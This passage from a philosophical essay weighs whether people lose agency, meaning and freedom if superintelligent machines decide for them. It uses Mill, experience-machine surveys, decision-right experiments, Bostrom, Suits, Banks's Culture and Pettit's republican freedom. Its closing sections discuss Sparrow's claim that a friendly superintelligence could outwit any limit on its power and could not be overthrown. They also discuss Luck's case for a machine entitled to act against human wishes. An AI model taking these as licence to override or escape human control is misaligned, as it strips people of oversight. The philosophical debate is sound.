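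Mill's point about development holds even if people can check the machine's aims, because he already assumes the advice is good. In the same chapter, he imagines "automatons in human form" that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss, even though he considers the men and women of his own day stunted. Because Mill was a utilitarian, it isn't obvious whether he valued people's powers for their own sake or for the happiness they bring. But he quotes with approval Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that "the end of man" is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers, which suggests he valued that development for its own sake.

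Even if people need to make decisions to develop their abilities, they could practise on decisions that aren't real. Mill compares the mind to a muscle, which grows only through use. But after machines took over heavy lifting, people could still build muscle at the gym, and pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators. A superintelligence could set people difficult problems and let them make mistakes while it ran society itself. The need for practice is a reason to give people real decisions only if they learn something from real consequences that they can't learn from simulated ones. That seems plausible for courage and responsibility, but less so for arithmetic.

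Machines' superior ability does not weaken the idea that a person's life should be their own work. Mill wrote that a sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. A man may know that a poet would write a better love letter, but that is not a reason to have the poet write his. This argument fits private life much better than politics. One voter among fifty million has very little part in shaping her country's tax code, so anyone who wants people to keep making collective decisions needs to explain why such a small part matters.

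The last reason is that deciding for people without asking them can be an insult. Suppose that a man of forty discovers that his sisters have secretly managed his money for years because they are better at it. He may be furious even though he is richer as a result, and pointing this out would be an odd reply. It is less clear whether a machine could insult people in this way. Parents don't insult a toddler by deciding for her, and a superintelligence might be further above adults in ability than adults are above toddlers. A machine that decided for everyone also wouldn't rank anybody below his neighbour. But if a few companies or officials put the machine in charge without asking, they would have treated everyone else as the sisters treated their brother. Asking first would avoid the insult, so people have a reason to demand that a handover have their consent, but not necessarily a reason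 to refuse one.

### The perfect adviser

Imagine that a woman named Ruth has an adviser that is never wrong about what would be best for her. It has no interests of its own, it speaks only when she asks, and she can dismiss it whenever she likes. She consults it about everything and always does what it recommends. She has an excellent job, good friends and a happy marriage.

Nobody has misruled or insulted Ruth. If her life lacks something, it must be that she hasn't developed her own judgement, or that her life isn't her own work. Whether either is true depends partly on what she asks. A driver who follows every instruction from her satnav has still chosen where to go. If Ruth decides what she wants from life and asks only how to get it, she is like someone who employs a very good expert. If she also asks what to want, she is closer to Kokotajlo's child king with his vizier.

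It also matters why she agrees. If the adviser explains its advice and she accepts it because the reasons convince her, she is using her judgement and the decision is arguably hers. But once she knows that the adviser is never wrong, she can skip the explanation and get equally good results. Most people presumably would when they were tired or busy.

Ruth never makes a mistake. Each time, she can expect a worse result if she ignores the advice, so if she cares only about results, she should always follow it. Any loss comes from the whole series of choices, so she won't find it by examining them one at a time. Ball's company owners are in a similar position.

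Anyone who thinks Ruth has lost something should accept that she ought sometimes to decide for herself, even if the result is worse. If deciding has final value, a perfect adviser would take that into account and sometimes tell her to make up her own mind. The example can't settle whether deciding has final value, but anyone who believes it does must say how much worse a result they would accept for it.

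### The experience machine

Ruth lives in the real world but decides very little. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a life that could feel full of decisions but would have no effect on the world outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give people any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. Users can choose their experiences for the rest of their lives in advance, and once inside they forget having chosen. Friendly and trustworthy aliens provide the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody has to stay out to help others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

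His target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Most people refuse to plug in, and for decades many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. In the better version of the argument, the best explanation for so many people refusing is that something besides experience matters. Showing that most people value reality isn't enough to show that reality is valuable, since most people also value wealth, and someone who doesn't is not thereby making a mistake. It is therefore important to know why people refuse.

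In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality to the machine in Nozick's original scenario. But about a third of them gave reasons that ignored the rules of the scenario, such as worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a good reason to stay out but doesn't show that staying out is better for *them*.

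Felipe De Brigard suspected status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 he reversed the question, telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version only 13% chose reality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as evidence of this bias. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because each version had only 24 students and those in this one were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). A more informative version told students only that their life outside was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% preferred to stay in the machine. In a similar test by Basil Smith, on a more varied group in two countries, 71% preferred to stay. These results are hard to explain if most people care greatly about reality and little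 about keeping the life they have.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in another way, by asking students what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. A small majority, 55%, thought he should connect. The share preferring reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's scenario. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant features of the story, and 12 each to choosing for a stranger and to the stranger's having no single status quo. Status quo bias therefore explains part of the usual preference for reality, perhaps a modest part, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias.

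Attachment to other people may explain much of the rest. Smith pointed out that leaving De Brigard's machine would mean losing everyone you know. In a later survey by Weijers, whose results are preliminary, 42% of 140 Americans thought that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for themselves. That share was 68% in a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, offers risk aversion as another explanation for refusing.

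Weijers's notes contain the most relevant comparison for the value of deciding. In a 2011 version of the stranger scenario, people inside the machine "still made autonomous decisions", whereas in the later version it only felt as though they did. If real decisions mattered a great deal to the students, far more of them should have recommended the first machine. Just over 60% recommended it, compared with 55% for the second, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The two groups also answered in different years, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against using the experience machine to show that deciding has final value.

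A study by Hindriks and Douven provides slight evidence for the opposite view. In it, 29% of people said they would use the experience machine, while 53% said they would take a pill that provides the pleasure but leaves them in the real world. So artificial pleasure was apparently not the whole objection, and some people may have minded losing their ability to act in the world. The pill may also have been more popular just because pills are more familiar.

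### What people pay to keep a decision

Surveys about an imaginary machine don't require people to give up anything, but economists have run experiments in which people give up real money to keep control of a decision or an outcome.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants bet on quiz questions. Each participant looked briefly at her own questions and a partner's, and estimated each person's chance of answering correctly. Then, with her estimates on the screen, she chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if she got a certain question right and one that paid $20 if her partner got a different question right. If she gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%, betting on herself lowered her expected winnings by $2.

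If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets. Overconfidence can't explain this, because the calculation already uses people's own estimates of themselves, inflated or not. Owens and colleagues' 2012 working paper also reports that giving people more information about their partner did little to reduce the effect. Still, the most common premium was zero, and some people preferred to bet on their partner even when it cost them money.

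The participants made the choice in both cases. They paid to have their winnings depend on their own work, which is closer to Sen's instrumental agency success than to having the right to decide.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), participants held the right to set the effort for a project that affected their own and other people's earnings, and stated the terms on which they would give that right to someone else. Keeping the right and giving it up each amounted to a gamble. Participants later put a cash value on the same gambles with no decision right attached. If someone had demanded a more valuable gamble in return for the right than the one she was giving up, the difference was the value she placed on the right itself. A large majority of participants valued the right beyond what it earned them.

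A simpler method comes from Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, whose online experiments had 1,422 participants around the world. They first asked each person to make ten choices between lotteries, to find two that she liked equally. She then said what she would pay to choose between those two herself rather than have another person choose for her. Since she liked both equally, choosing could not get her a better result. On average, people would pay 5% of the lottery's expected value, but the average conceals a disagreement:

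| Attitude to choosing | Share of people | Average price, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person, the average price fell by half. People therefore seem to have been paying partly for freedom from another person's choice, which fits the idea that it is insulting to have someone else decide for you. However, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to separate three motives for keeping control: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. The tasks differed, so both findings may be right, but we can't yet say which of the five reasons explains why people pay to keep control.

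We also don't know whether people would treat a superintelligence more like a person or more like a coin. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let people delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to a human or an AI. Participants delegated too little to both, even when told the delegate performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. People may accept more delegation if they keep a little influence over the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites earlier research in which people refused to use far better forecasting algorithms unless they could slightly affect the result. If a token adjustment satisfies people's wish for authorship, a machine could easily allow one while making every important decision itself.

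These experiments show that many people want to decide, or to rely on themselves, for reasons beyond getting a better result, but not that deciding is worth wanting. People also pay extra for lucky number plates, and that doesn't show that the numbers are valuable in themselves. Anyone who infers from the 54% that deciding is good in itself would also need to explain why the 27% who pay to avoid it don't show that it is bad.

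The amounts people give up to choose for themselves are also small. Someone who would give up 14% of a lottery's value to choose for herself would presumably let a machine choose if it could increase that value by half. If these figures applied to every decision, we would expect people to hand over their decisions to any machine that was much better at making them. But the amount someone would accept to give up one decision may be a poor guide to what they would accept to give up all of them. A man might accept five pounds to let a colleague choose his lunch, but refuse any sum to let the colleague choose every meal for the rest of his life.

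### The case that deciding has no final value

Welfarists hold that only how well lives go for those who live them ultimately matters. A welfarist could count deciding for oneself as part of what makes a life go well, but many don't, and hedonists can't, because they count only pleasure and pain as mattering in themselves. Welfarists who don't can still explain why people feel that deciding for themselves matters. For most of history, people who let others run their lives risked exploitation, so a general dislike of handing over decisions helped protect people. That dislike might persist in a laboratory where there is nothing to fear, just as a taste for sugar persists when food is plentiful.

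People who think deciding for oneself is valuable for its own sake sometimes compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In one, a person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, while in the other she only experiences doing so in a machine. Most people seem to think the real life is better. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real novelist and scientist also helps others, so we may be judging her life to be morally better, not better for her. If so, the comparison gives us little evidence about whether deciding is good for the person who decides.

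The welfarist's case is strongest where decisions affect other people. Suppose that citizens insist on setting health policy themselves, and ten thousand people die who would have lived under the machine's policy. It would be hard to justify this to the bereaved by saying that the citizens chose the policy themselves. Someone who believes that deciding for oneself has final value doesn't have to defend the citizens' choice, because something can be good in itself and still matter less than ten thousand lives. But on that view, the case for letting people decide gets weaker as the machines improve.

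A welfarist would still let people make many decisions. Those who enjoy choosing would be happier if they could, and those who dislike it could leave it to the machine. She would value these decisions only for the happiness they bring, so she would have no objection to taking back any that made people miserable.

Some religious traditions deny the value of deciding for oneself. Christian monks and nuns vow obedience, and both Christians and Muslims speak of submitting to God's will as the right use of human freedom. On this view, insisting on one's own way before a wiser being is closer to pride than to dignity. Obedience can also develop a person by teaching her patience and making her less self-absorbed, so Mill was mistaken if he thought that only choosing does this.

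These traditions support less deference to machines than they might seem to. Believers obey God because they think he made them, loves them and has a right to their obedience, not merely because he knows more than they do. Superior intelligence alone would not establish any of these things about a machine, and many believers would call it idolatry to treat one in the same way. Their obedience is also supposed to be willing. A novice in a monastery usually spends years finding out whether she can live under obedience before making her final vows, which nobody else can make for her.

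## Whether effort has value when machines could do everything

Ruth's perfect adviser only tells her what to do. If it recommends learning Portuguese, she still has to study the verbs. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where even that effort is unnecessary. He supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what anyone would then have a reason to do.

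### Which activities lose their point

As Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all the paid work. Bostrom considers this a fairly superficial problem because a society could teach people to live well with free time, through hobbies, art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life. People would still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn things.

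In deep redundancy, they would lose those reasons as well. Tiny robots could condition Ruth's body while she slept, and a machine could write Portuguese directly into her brain. Udell remarks in *David Udell's Shortform* that studying from books to learn would then be "just masochism". Even parents might be redundant. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could be a perfect substitute parent, so that you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". According to Arena's *A Solved World*, Bostrom finds that many activities people think of as valuable in themselves lose much of their appeal once they stop being useful.

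Some of this requires more than superintelligence, because rewriting a brain is a separate technology. The Independent describes Bostrom's world as years or millennia away. People could live with shallow redundancy for a long time before then.

Some of the examples are also more convincing than others. A machine can make a person redundant only if she could describe what she wants without mentioning who does it. Fitness and knowing Portuguese can be described this way. But Bostrom accepts that a child's drawing for her parents is an exception. A machine could draw a better picture, but the parents want hers. The same seems true of apologising, keeping a promise or visiting a friend in hospital, since a machine can't do these on someone's behalf.

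Parenting is partly like fitness and partly like the drawing. If all that matters is that the child grows up healthy, kind and well educated, the machine should do it. But many parents want to bring up their children themselves, and many children want their own parents to do it. Those wishes could justify a slightly worse upbringing, though not a much worse one.

### What Bostrom thinks would remain

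Bostrom is optimistic about life in such a world partly because he thinks other good things might make up for a loss of meaning. People could have intense pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty", with all their intellectual and emotional capacities engaged. That may be true, but in arguing this way he concedes that something is missing. Hammerton points out that we can't know whether these goods would make up for the loss without an account of how to weigh meaning against pleasure, and Bostrom doesn't defend one.

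People also need not be passive, because machines could design demanding tasks for them, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Such a task could be absorbing, but it is hard to make success matter. A machine could withhold medicine from a patient until the patient's brother solved a puzzle. This would give the brother a purpose, but he would be right to hate the machine. If the machine provided the medicine anyway, he could give up on the puzzle without making anyone worse off.

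Bostrom's most ambitious argument is about meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces value, so people whose efforts are all redundant could not have one. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities to do so than people have now, and he develops his own theory on which that can be enough. This plausibly describes what a contemplative nun or a devoted concertgoer gets from life. But it doesn't show that people would still have agency, because someone can appreciate a good world without bringing any of it about.

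### A life made of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already imagined people with nothing useful to do, and thought they would play games. In *The Grasshopper*, his 1978 book, he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts:

- The prelusory goal is a result that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
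- The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- The lusory attitude is accepting those rules because they make the game possible.

In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka describes a farmer who harvests his field inefficiently, by hand, because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing a game, because he would gladly use the machine. If somebody gave him a harvester and he kept using his scythe for the challenge, he would be playing one, even though his movements were the same. Superintelligence would give people the same choice in nearly every kind of work, so those who kept working for the challenge would be playing games too.

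In Suits's utopia, everyone has all the goods, company and health they want, so nobody needs to do anything to get something else. One character builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concludes that games would be everyone's main activity, and therefore that they are the supreme good.

A reviewer of the third edition, in *The Grasshopper* (2018), doubts that games would be the only thing left to do. A machine could play the violin for us, but playing music is a different experience from hearing it, so learning the violin isn't an inefficient route to the same result. The reviewer also notes that many games need other people, who may not want to play. Hurka rejects the claim about the supreme good too, because he thinks many other activities and states are about as valuable. Even if everyone in utopia did nothing but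 play, that might only show that the other good things had become unavailable.

Suits himself saw that people might find life worth living only if they believed their work was necessary, so they would have to be deceived or lose the will to go on. Research Outreach describes this as a choice between "mass delusion and existential oblivion", and reports a solution from Dr Vossen, who suggests that the goal of life may be the absorbed state of being "in the zone", and that utopians would devise magnificent games to reach it. But if that state is what matters, a machine that could edit brains might produce it directly, and the games would be redundant too.

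### Why difficulty might be good

Hurka thinks games are valuable mainly because they are difficult. He argues that difficulty explains what counts as an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. His other argument starts from the experience machine, whose users think they are climbing Everest but aren't. He infers that it is good to be connected to reality, by knowing things and achieving things.

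He uses a simple model to show why complex achievements are worth more. Suppose that reaching a goal requires two smaller goals, and each of those requires two smaller ones still. There are seven goals in all. Each is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it:

- The four smallest goals are worth 1 each, which makes 4.
- The two goals in the middle are worth 3 each, which makes 6.
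- The main goal is worth 7.

The total is 17 units, compared with 7 for seven unrelated goals. Hurka presents the numbers as an illustration and adds that variety and precision also count. A complex goal is hard to reach because a person can fail at many points and has to keep track of them all.

On this model, if an office requires nine forms and four signatures for a stapler, buying one becomes quite an achievement, though most people would call it a waste of an afternoon. Hurka can reply that the clerk, unlike an amateur golfer, doesn't want the obstacles, and he thinks that choosing an activity *because* it is difficult adds a further value. But his theory still gives the forms some value even when everyone resents them.

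He admits that he can't easily explain why people admire weightlifters, whose success depends partly on brute strength. The philosopher Gwen Bradford explains this better in her 2015 book *Achievement*. She measures difficulty by how much intense effort something takes, and finds value in exercising the will as well as reason. On this view, a man learning to walk again after a stroke can achieve more by crossing a room than an athlete does by running a mile. How easily the athlete or a machine could cross the same room is irrelevant to his achievement.

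Other philosophers think Hurka overstates the importance of achievement. Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main good in games is play. Nguyen, in *Defending Games*, thinks the struggle can be valuable in many ways, including as an aesthetic experience. If either is right, people who play tennis badly may still get most of its value.

### The mountain and the cable car

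Suppose Ingrid spends a day climbing a mountain while a cable car takes passengers to the same view every ten minutes. She wants to reach the top, but only by climbing. Hurka gives a similar example in a later New Statesman piece (2019), where he says a mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride. The cable car doesn't make her climb any easier, so on Hurka's and Bradford's accounts the climb is worth as much as it was before anyone built the cable car.

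Suppose a man at the summit hut needs insulin. Before the cable car was built, someone had to carry it up, and a strong climber might have saved his life. Today Ingrid should send it by cable car. If she insisted on carrying it to make her climb more meaningful, she would be using a sick man for the sake of her hobby. She can still choose a difficult climb, but she can't make it a rescue without leaving someone else worse off.

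Ingrid's climb also lacks something if nothing depends on whether she succeeds. If she turned back just below the summit, she would be disappointed, but nobody at the hut would go without anything they needed. Hurka accepts that, of two equally difficult activities, one that also produces something good is better. So by his own theory, a world in which climbing was the most important thing anyone did would lack some of the value that a doctor or a farmer creates now.

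This loss is easy to exaggerate. Nobody needs Ingrid to reach the summit today, and she may still count the climb among the best days of her life. Many paid jobs don't seem to matter much either. But when she comes down, she goes home to children who need dinner and patients who need her at eight the next morning. Her games are a break from a life in which other people depend on her, and it is harder to say what they would be like if they weren't a break from anything.

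### The Culture

John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, presents a choice between two utopias in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). In the cyborg utopia, people upgrade their bodies and minds to keep up with machines and go on doing things that matter. In the virtual utopia, they give up that ambition and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits, inside or outside a computer simulation. Danaher cautiously prefers the virtual utopia, partly because cyborgs might have to go on competing and working as people do now.

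Besides playing games or competing with machines, citizens could keep making certain decisions themselves without being the best at making them, just as a child can draw for her parents without being the best artist in the house.

The best-known picture of something like the virtual utopia is the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks describes human labour there as indistinguishable from play or a hobby. There is no money, disease or exploitation, and people usually live about four centuries. According to *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, the Minds hold all the power.

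Banks wrote that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that a stable civilisation has to balance freedom against the need to contribute. The Culture does this partly through its Contact section, which interferes in less advanced societies for their own good. Most citizens take no part in that work, but it lets them feel "vicariously useful". Earlier in the same essay, Banks argues that a planned economy needs the "continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry" in setting its goals. He then says the Culture has gone beyond such an economy, but doesn't explain what became of the participation.

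In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains that the Minds, the superintelligent machines that run Iain M. Banks's fictional Culture, have taken over the role of main character. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly save Narnia from a witch, but Aslan musters the armies and defeats her, so "the kids are just along for the ride". He thinks that even perfectly considerate Minds that never meddled in people's lives would leave them with nothing important to do. Good works can't justify the citizens' lives, because the Minds could do them faster and better, and giving people "cute little roles" to supply meaning would not help.

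He would like humans to become more intelligent at a pace that is good for them, until they grow into Minds. In the meantime, he would keep superintelligent persons "off the local playing field", or give newly created people emotions that don't make them feel overshadowed. Partly to avoid overshadowing people, he wants the first superintelligence to have no experiences of its own, so that it could help them without being a character in the story.

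One reader replied that people in the Culture *do* need the Minds, to protect them from humans who want to seize power. Another asked what would happen when someone chose to grow up much faster than everybody else. That person would become the new main character, and the others might feel just as redundant even though this one had started out human. Yudkowsky could limit how fast people can improve themselves, but that would take away some of the freedom he wants them to have.

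It is also unclear whose story Yudkowsky has in mind. A bus driver in Leeds is a main character in her own family but not in the history of intelligent life, so the arrival of Minds need not demote her. Part of the loss he describes is therefore a loss to humanity as a whole, which most individuals might hardly notice. But today the bus driver's daughter could become a scientist or a prime minister whose work changed everyone's lives, and in the Culture almost no child could do that.

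### Evidence from lives without necessary work

Chess is one activity that people have kept pursuing after machines surpassed them at it. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and programs have since become far stronger than any human. In December 2022, the website Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members. The site bans players it catches secretly using a program, which fits Suits's theory, since they have reached the prelusory goal by forbidden means.

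That number counts registered accounts, many of them inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series about chess both brought in players. A larger problem is that chess was already a game. Nobody's basic needs depended on the discovery of a better opening, and nearly every player already knew that someone else was better. The survival of chess shows that people can enjoy an activity at which machines beat them, but not how they would feel if machines also beat them at medicine and raising children.

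Lottery winners receive money they didn't work for, so studying them might show how people fare when they no longer have to earn a living. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw and received 3,362 responses, covering prizes worth $277 million. They compared players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so luck alone should explain any difference in well-being.

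| Outcome | Effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

The effect on life satisfaction was small, about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it showed no sign of fading over time. So unearned money did not ruin these people's lives, contrary to the popular story about lottery winners.

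Most Swedish lottery winners didn't stop working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that winning reduced people's earnings only modestly. Among married winners, according to J-PAL, earnings fell by about 1 krona for every 100 kronor won. This doesn't prove that they loved their jobs, because the average prize of roughly $106,000 was too little for most people to retire on. About half of those surveyed left a question about work blank, probably because they had retired. Although the study is good evidence of how people respond to being somewhat richer, it is poor evidence of how they would respond to having nothing useful to do.

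Social scientists studying life without work often turn to Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory that employed most families closed at the end of the 1920s. In a 1933 study, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the unemployed did not fill their free time with reading and politics. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free. Men walked slowly, stood about in the street and struggled to say how they had spent the day.

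Lindqvist and colleagues compared their results with British research on major life events and found that becoming unemployed had a much larger effect on well-being in the first year than a $100,000 prize had in the long run.

The villagers of Marienthal were also poor, and some were hungry. They had been brought up to think that a man should have a job, and they knew that men elsewhere still had one. In a rich society where nobody worked, people would have no reason to feel that they had failed, and schools could prepare them for leisure, as Bostrom recommends. It is more useful to compare the village's men with its women, who were just as poor. Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had meals to cook, clothes to mend and children to look after, and their days stayed much more structured than the men's. Machines that could do everything could also do that household work.

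## Whether people can be free under a kind but stronger machine

Citizens of the Culture do much as they please, and the Minds rarely stop them, though they could. On one common view of freedom, this power doesn't matter, since people are free if nobody gets in their way. On an older view, the citizens aren't free at all, because the Minds could stop them.

### The slave of a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived the older view, which he calls republican because he traces it to the Roman republic. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he explained that for the Romans being free meant not having a "boss", and that their standard example was a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interfered and let the slave choose his own work, friends and religion, the Romans considered the slave unfree because he needed his master's permission, which the master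 could withdraw at any time. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be as free as any citizen.

For Pettit, freedom is therefore the absence of domination. In 1997 he set out three conditions for domination, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow later applied to machines in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). One party dominates another to the extent that:

- it has the capacity to interfere,
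- it can do so on an arbitrary basis,
- and it can do so in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), interference covers more than force. It includes removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving her about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these.

Interference is "arbitrary" when the person affected has no control over it, even if it is neither cruel nor capricious. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) gives the example of a man who hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for the key tonight and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his terms. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she had decided that he drinks too much, even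 if she were right.

Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. He thinks these are protected well enough if people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. He calls this the eyeball test. An employer who could sack his staff for their politics dominates them even if he lets them say what they like at election time.

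Some philosophers think Pettit has misdescribed the slave's problem. Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter hold that other people's power reduces our freedom only to the extent that they are likely to use it. Niko Kolodny thinks the wrong is being ranked below somebody else. Simpson observes that "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like a complaint, while "She could interfere, but she will not" sounds like a reassurance, though both state the same facts. With human masters the dispute has limited practical importance, because no real slave owner was reliable enough for his slaves to stop worrying. It matters more with machines, because somebody might build one that people could rely on not to interfere.

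### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said he would like that. Sparrow argues that even this lucky outcome would be slavery. Morgan Luck set out the argument as numbered premises in a reply, *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), and it runs roughly as follows:

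1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of Sparrow's paper defends the fourth premise. He argues that a machine that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He takes more seriously a machine that behaves like a good civil service, asking people what they want and then doing it. But he argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government must offer reasons its citizens accept, and that when they don't accept them, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort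 by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might offer excellent reasons, but people could not overthrow it if those who worry about such machines are right that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. Creating one would be a trust handoff, and Sparrow claims that the handoff alone makes people unfree.

He adds that people would pander to the machine, as dogs and cats do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while guessing how it might react. This part of the argument is weaker, because people might get used to a machine that had been gentle for generations, as many cats seem to get used to their owners. But the comparison with pets doesn't depend on fear, because an owner may adore her cat and still decide whether it has kittens and when the vet should put it down.

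Sparrow concludes that trying to make AI friendly is a distraction, and that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence should reconsider whether to do that research.

### Luck's reply

Luck applies Sparrow's argument to God instead of the machine. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should want God not to exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find that very hard to accept, so they must reject one of the argument's premises.

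Some people would accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, has written that he hopes there is no God. Luck also has a particular kind of God in mind, taken from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. This God is good by nature, because a being that knows everything and has no irrational impulses always does what it believes is best. Someone could be happy to live under a God who *cannot* do wrong and still object to a machine that hasn't done wrong so far.

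Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and he doesn't dispute that domination reduces freedom. He rejects the first premise, at least if it means that people should want to be as free as possible. He imagines two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent, and plan to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In the first, the machine cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against those interests and stops them. The second future is better, even though the machine dominates humanity in it.

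Luck infers that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be alongside a power that would interfere only when it was right to. He finds a partial precedent in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view of parents. She argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent, because removing their power would deprive children of care and intimacy, which they need more than freedom from domination. She asks parents to use the least dominating arrangement that still provides both. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes justified, not that adults are like children.

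The alien example shows that freedom can be worth giving up, but Sparrow already allows for circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. He wants them to admit what they would be giving up. The second premise is the one that needs changing. People can want to be free and still accept some domination, just as a woman can want to avoid pain and still choose to have an operation. If the second premise were only that people have a strong reason not to want to be dominated, the conclusion would be that they have a strong reason not to want a friendly superintelligence. Sparrow's wording is close to this, so Luck's reply weakens the numbered version of the argument more than the original.

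Preventing the massacre may not require domination either. Before they became decadent, people could have asked the machine to stop them from ever committing one, and kept the right to withdraw the request after a long delay. The machine would be like the friend with the key. Their descendants might object that they never asked for this, but the same is true of citizens born under an old constitution.

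### A machine without a will

Traffic lights stop drivers but aren't their masters, because they have no will of their own. If a superintelligence had no will of its own either, perhaps it couldn't be anyone's master. Pettit's theory supports this up to a point, because he thinks only an agent can dominate, and only if it knows it has the power to interfere.

But Pettit doesn't set the bar for agency very high. As Simpson explains, he counts something as an agent if its attitudes are reliably consistent and others can talk to it and deal with it to mutual benefit. Companies and states pass this test, whether or not they are conscious, and a machine that negotiated treaties would too. The machine would fail to meet the second requirement only if people kept it ignorant of its own power, which would be difficult with something cleverer than they are.

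A less capable machine might have no will of its own, but someone may still control it, as the highways department controls traffic lights. If one company could reset the machine that runs the courts and the food supply, that company would be the master. If nobody could reset it, people would have no master, but they would have no more control over the machine than over the weather. Republican freedom, which requires only that nobody dominate them, therefore isn't everything they might want to keep.

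### A machine that must serve people's interests

Engineers might instead give the machine a will and fix its aims so that it always had to serve people's interests. Its power would then seem not to be arbitrary in the sense Pettit used in his 1997 book, where an act is arbitrary when nothing forces the person who chooses it to track the interests of those it affects.

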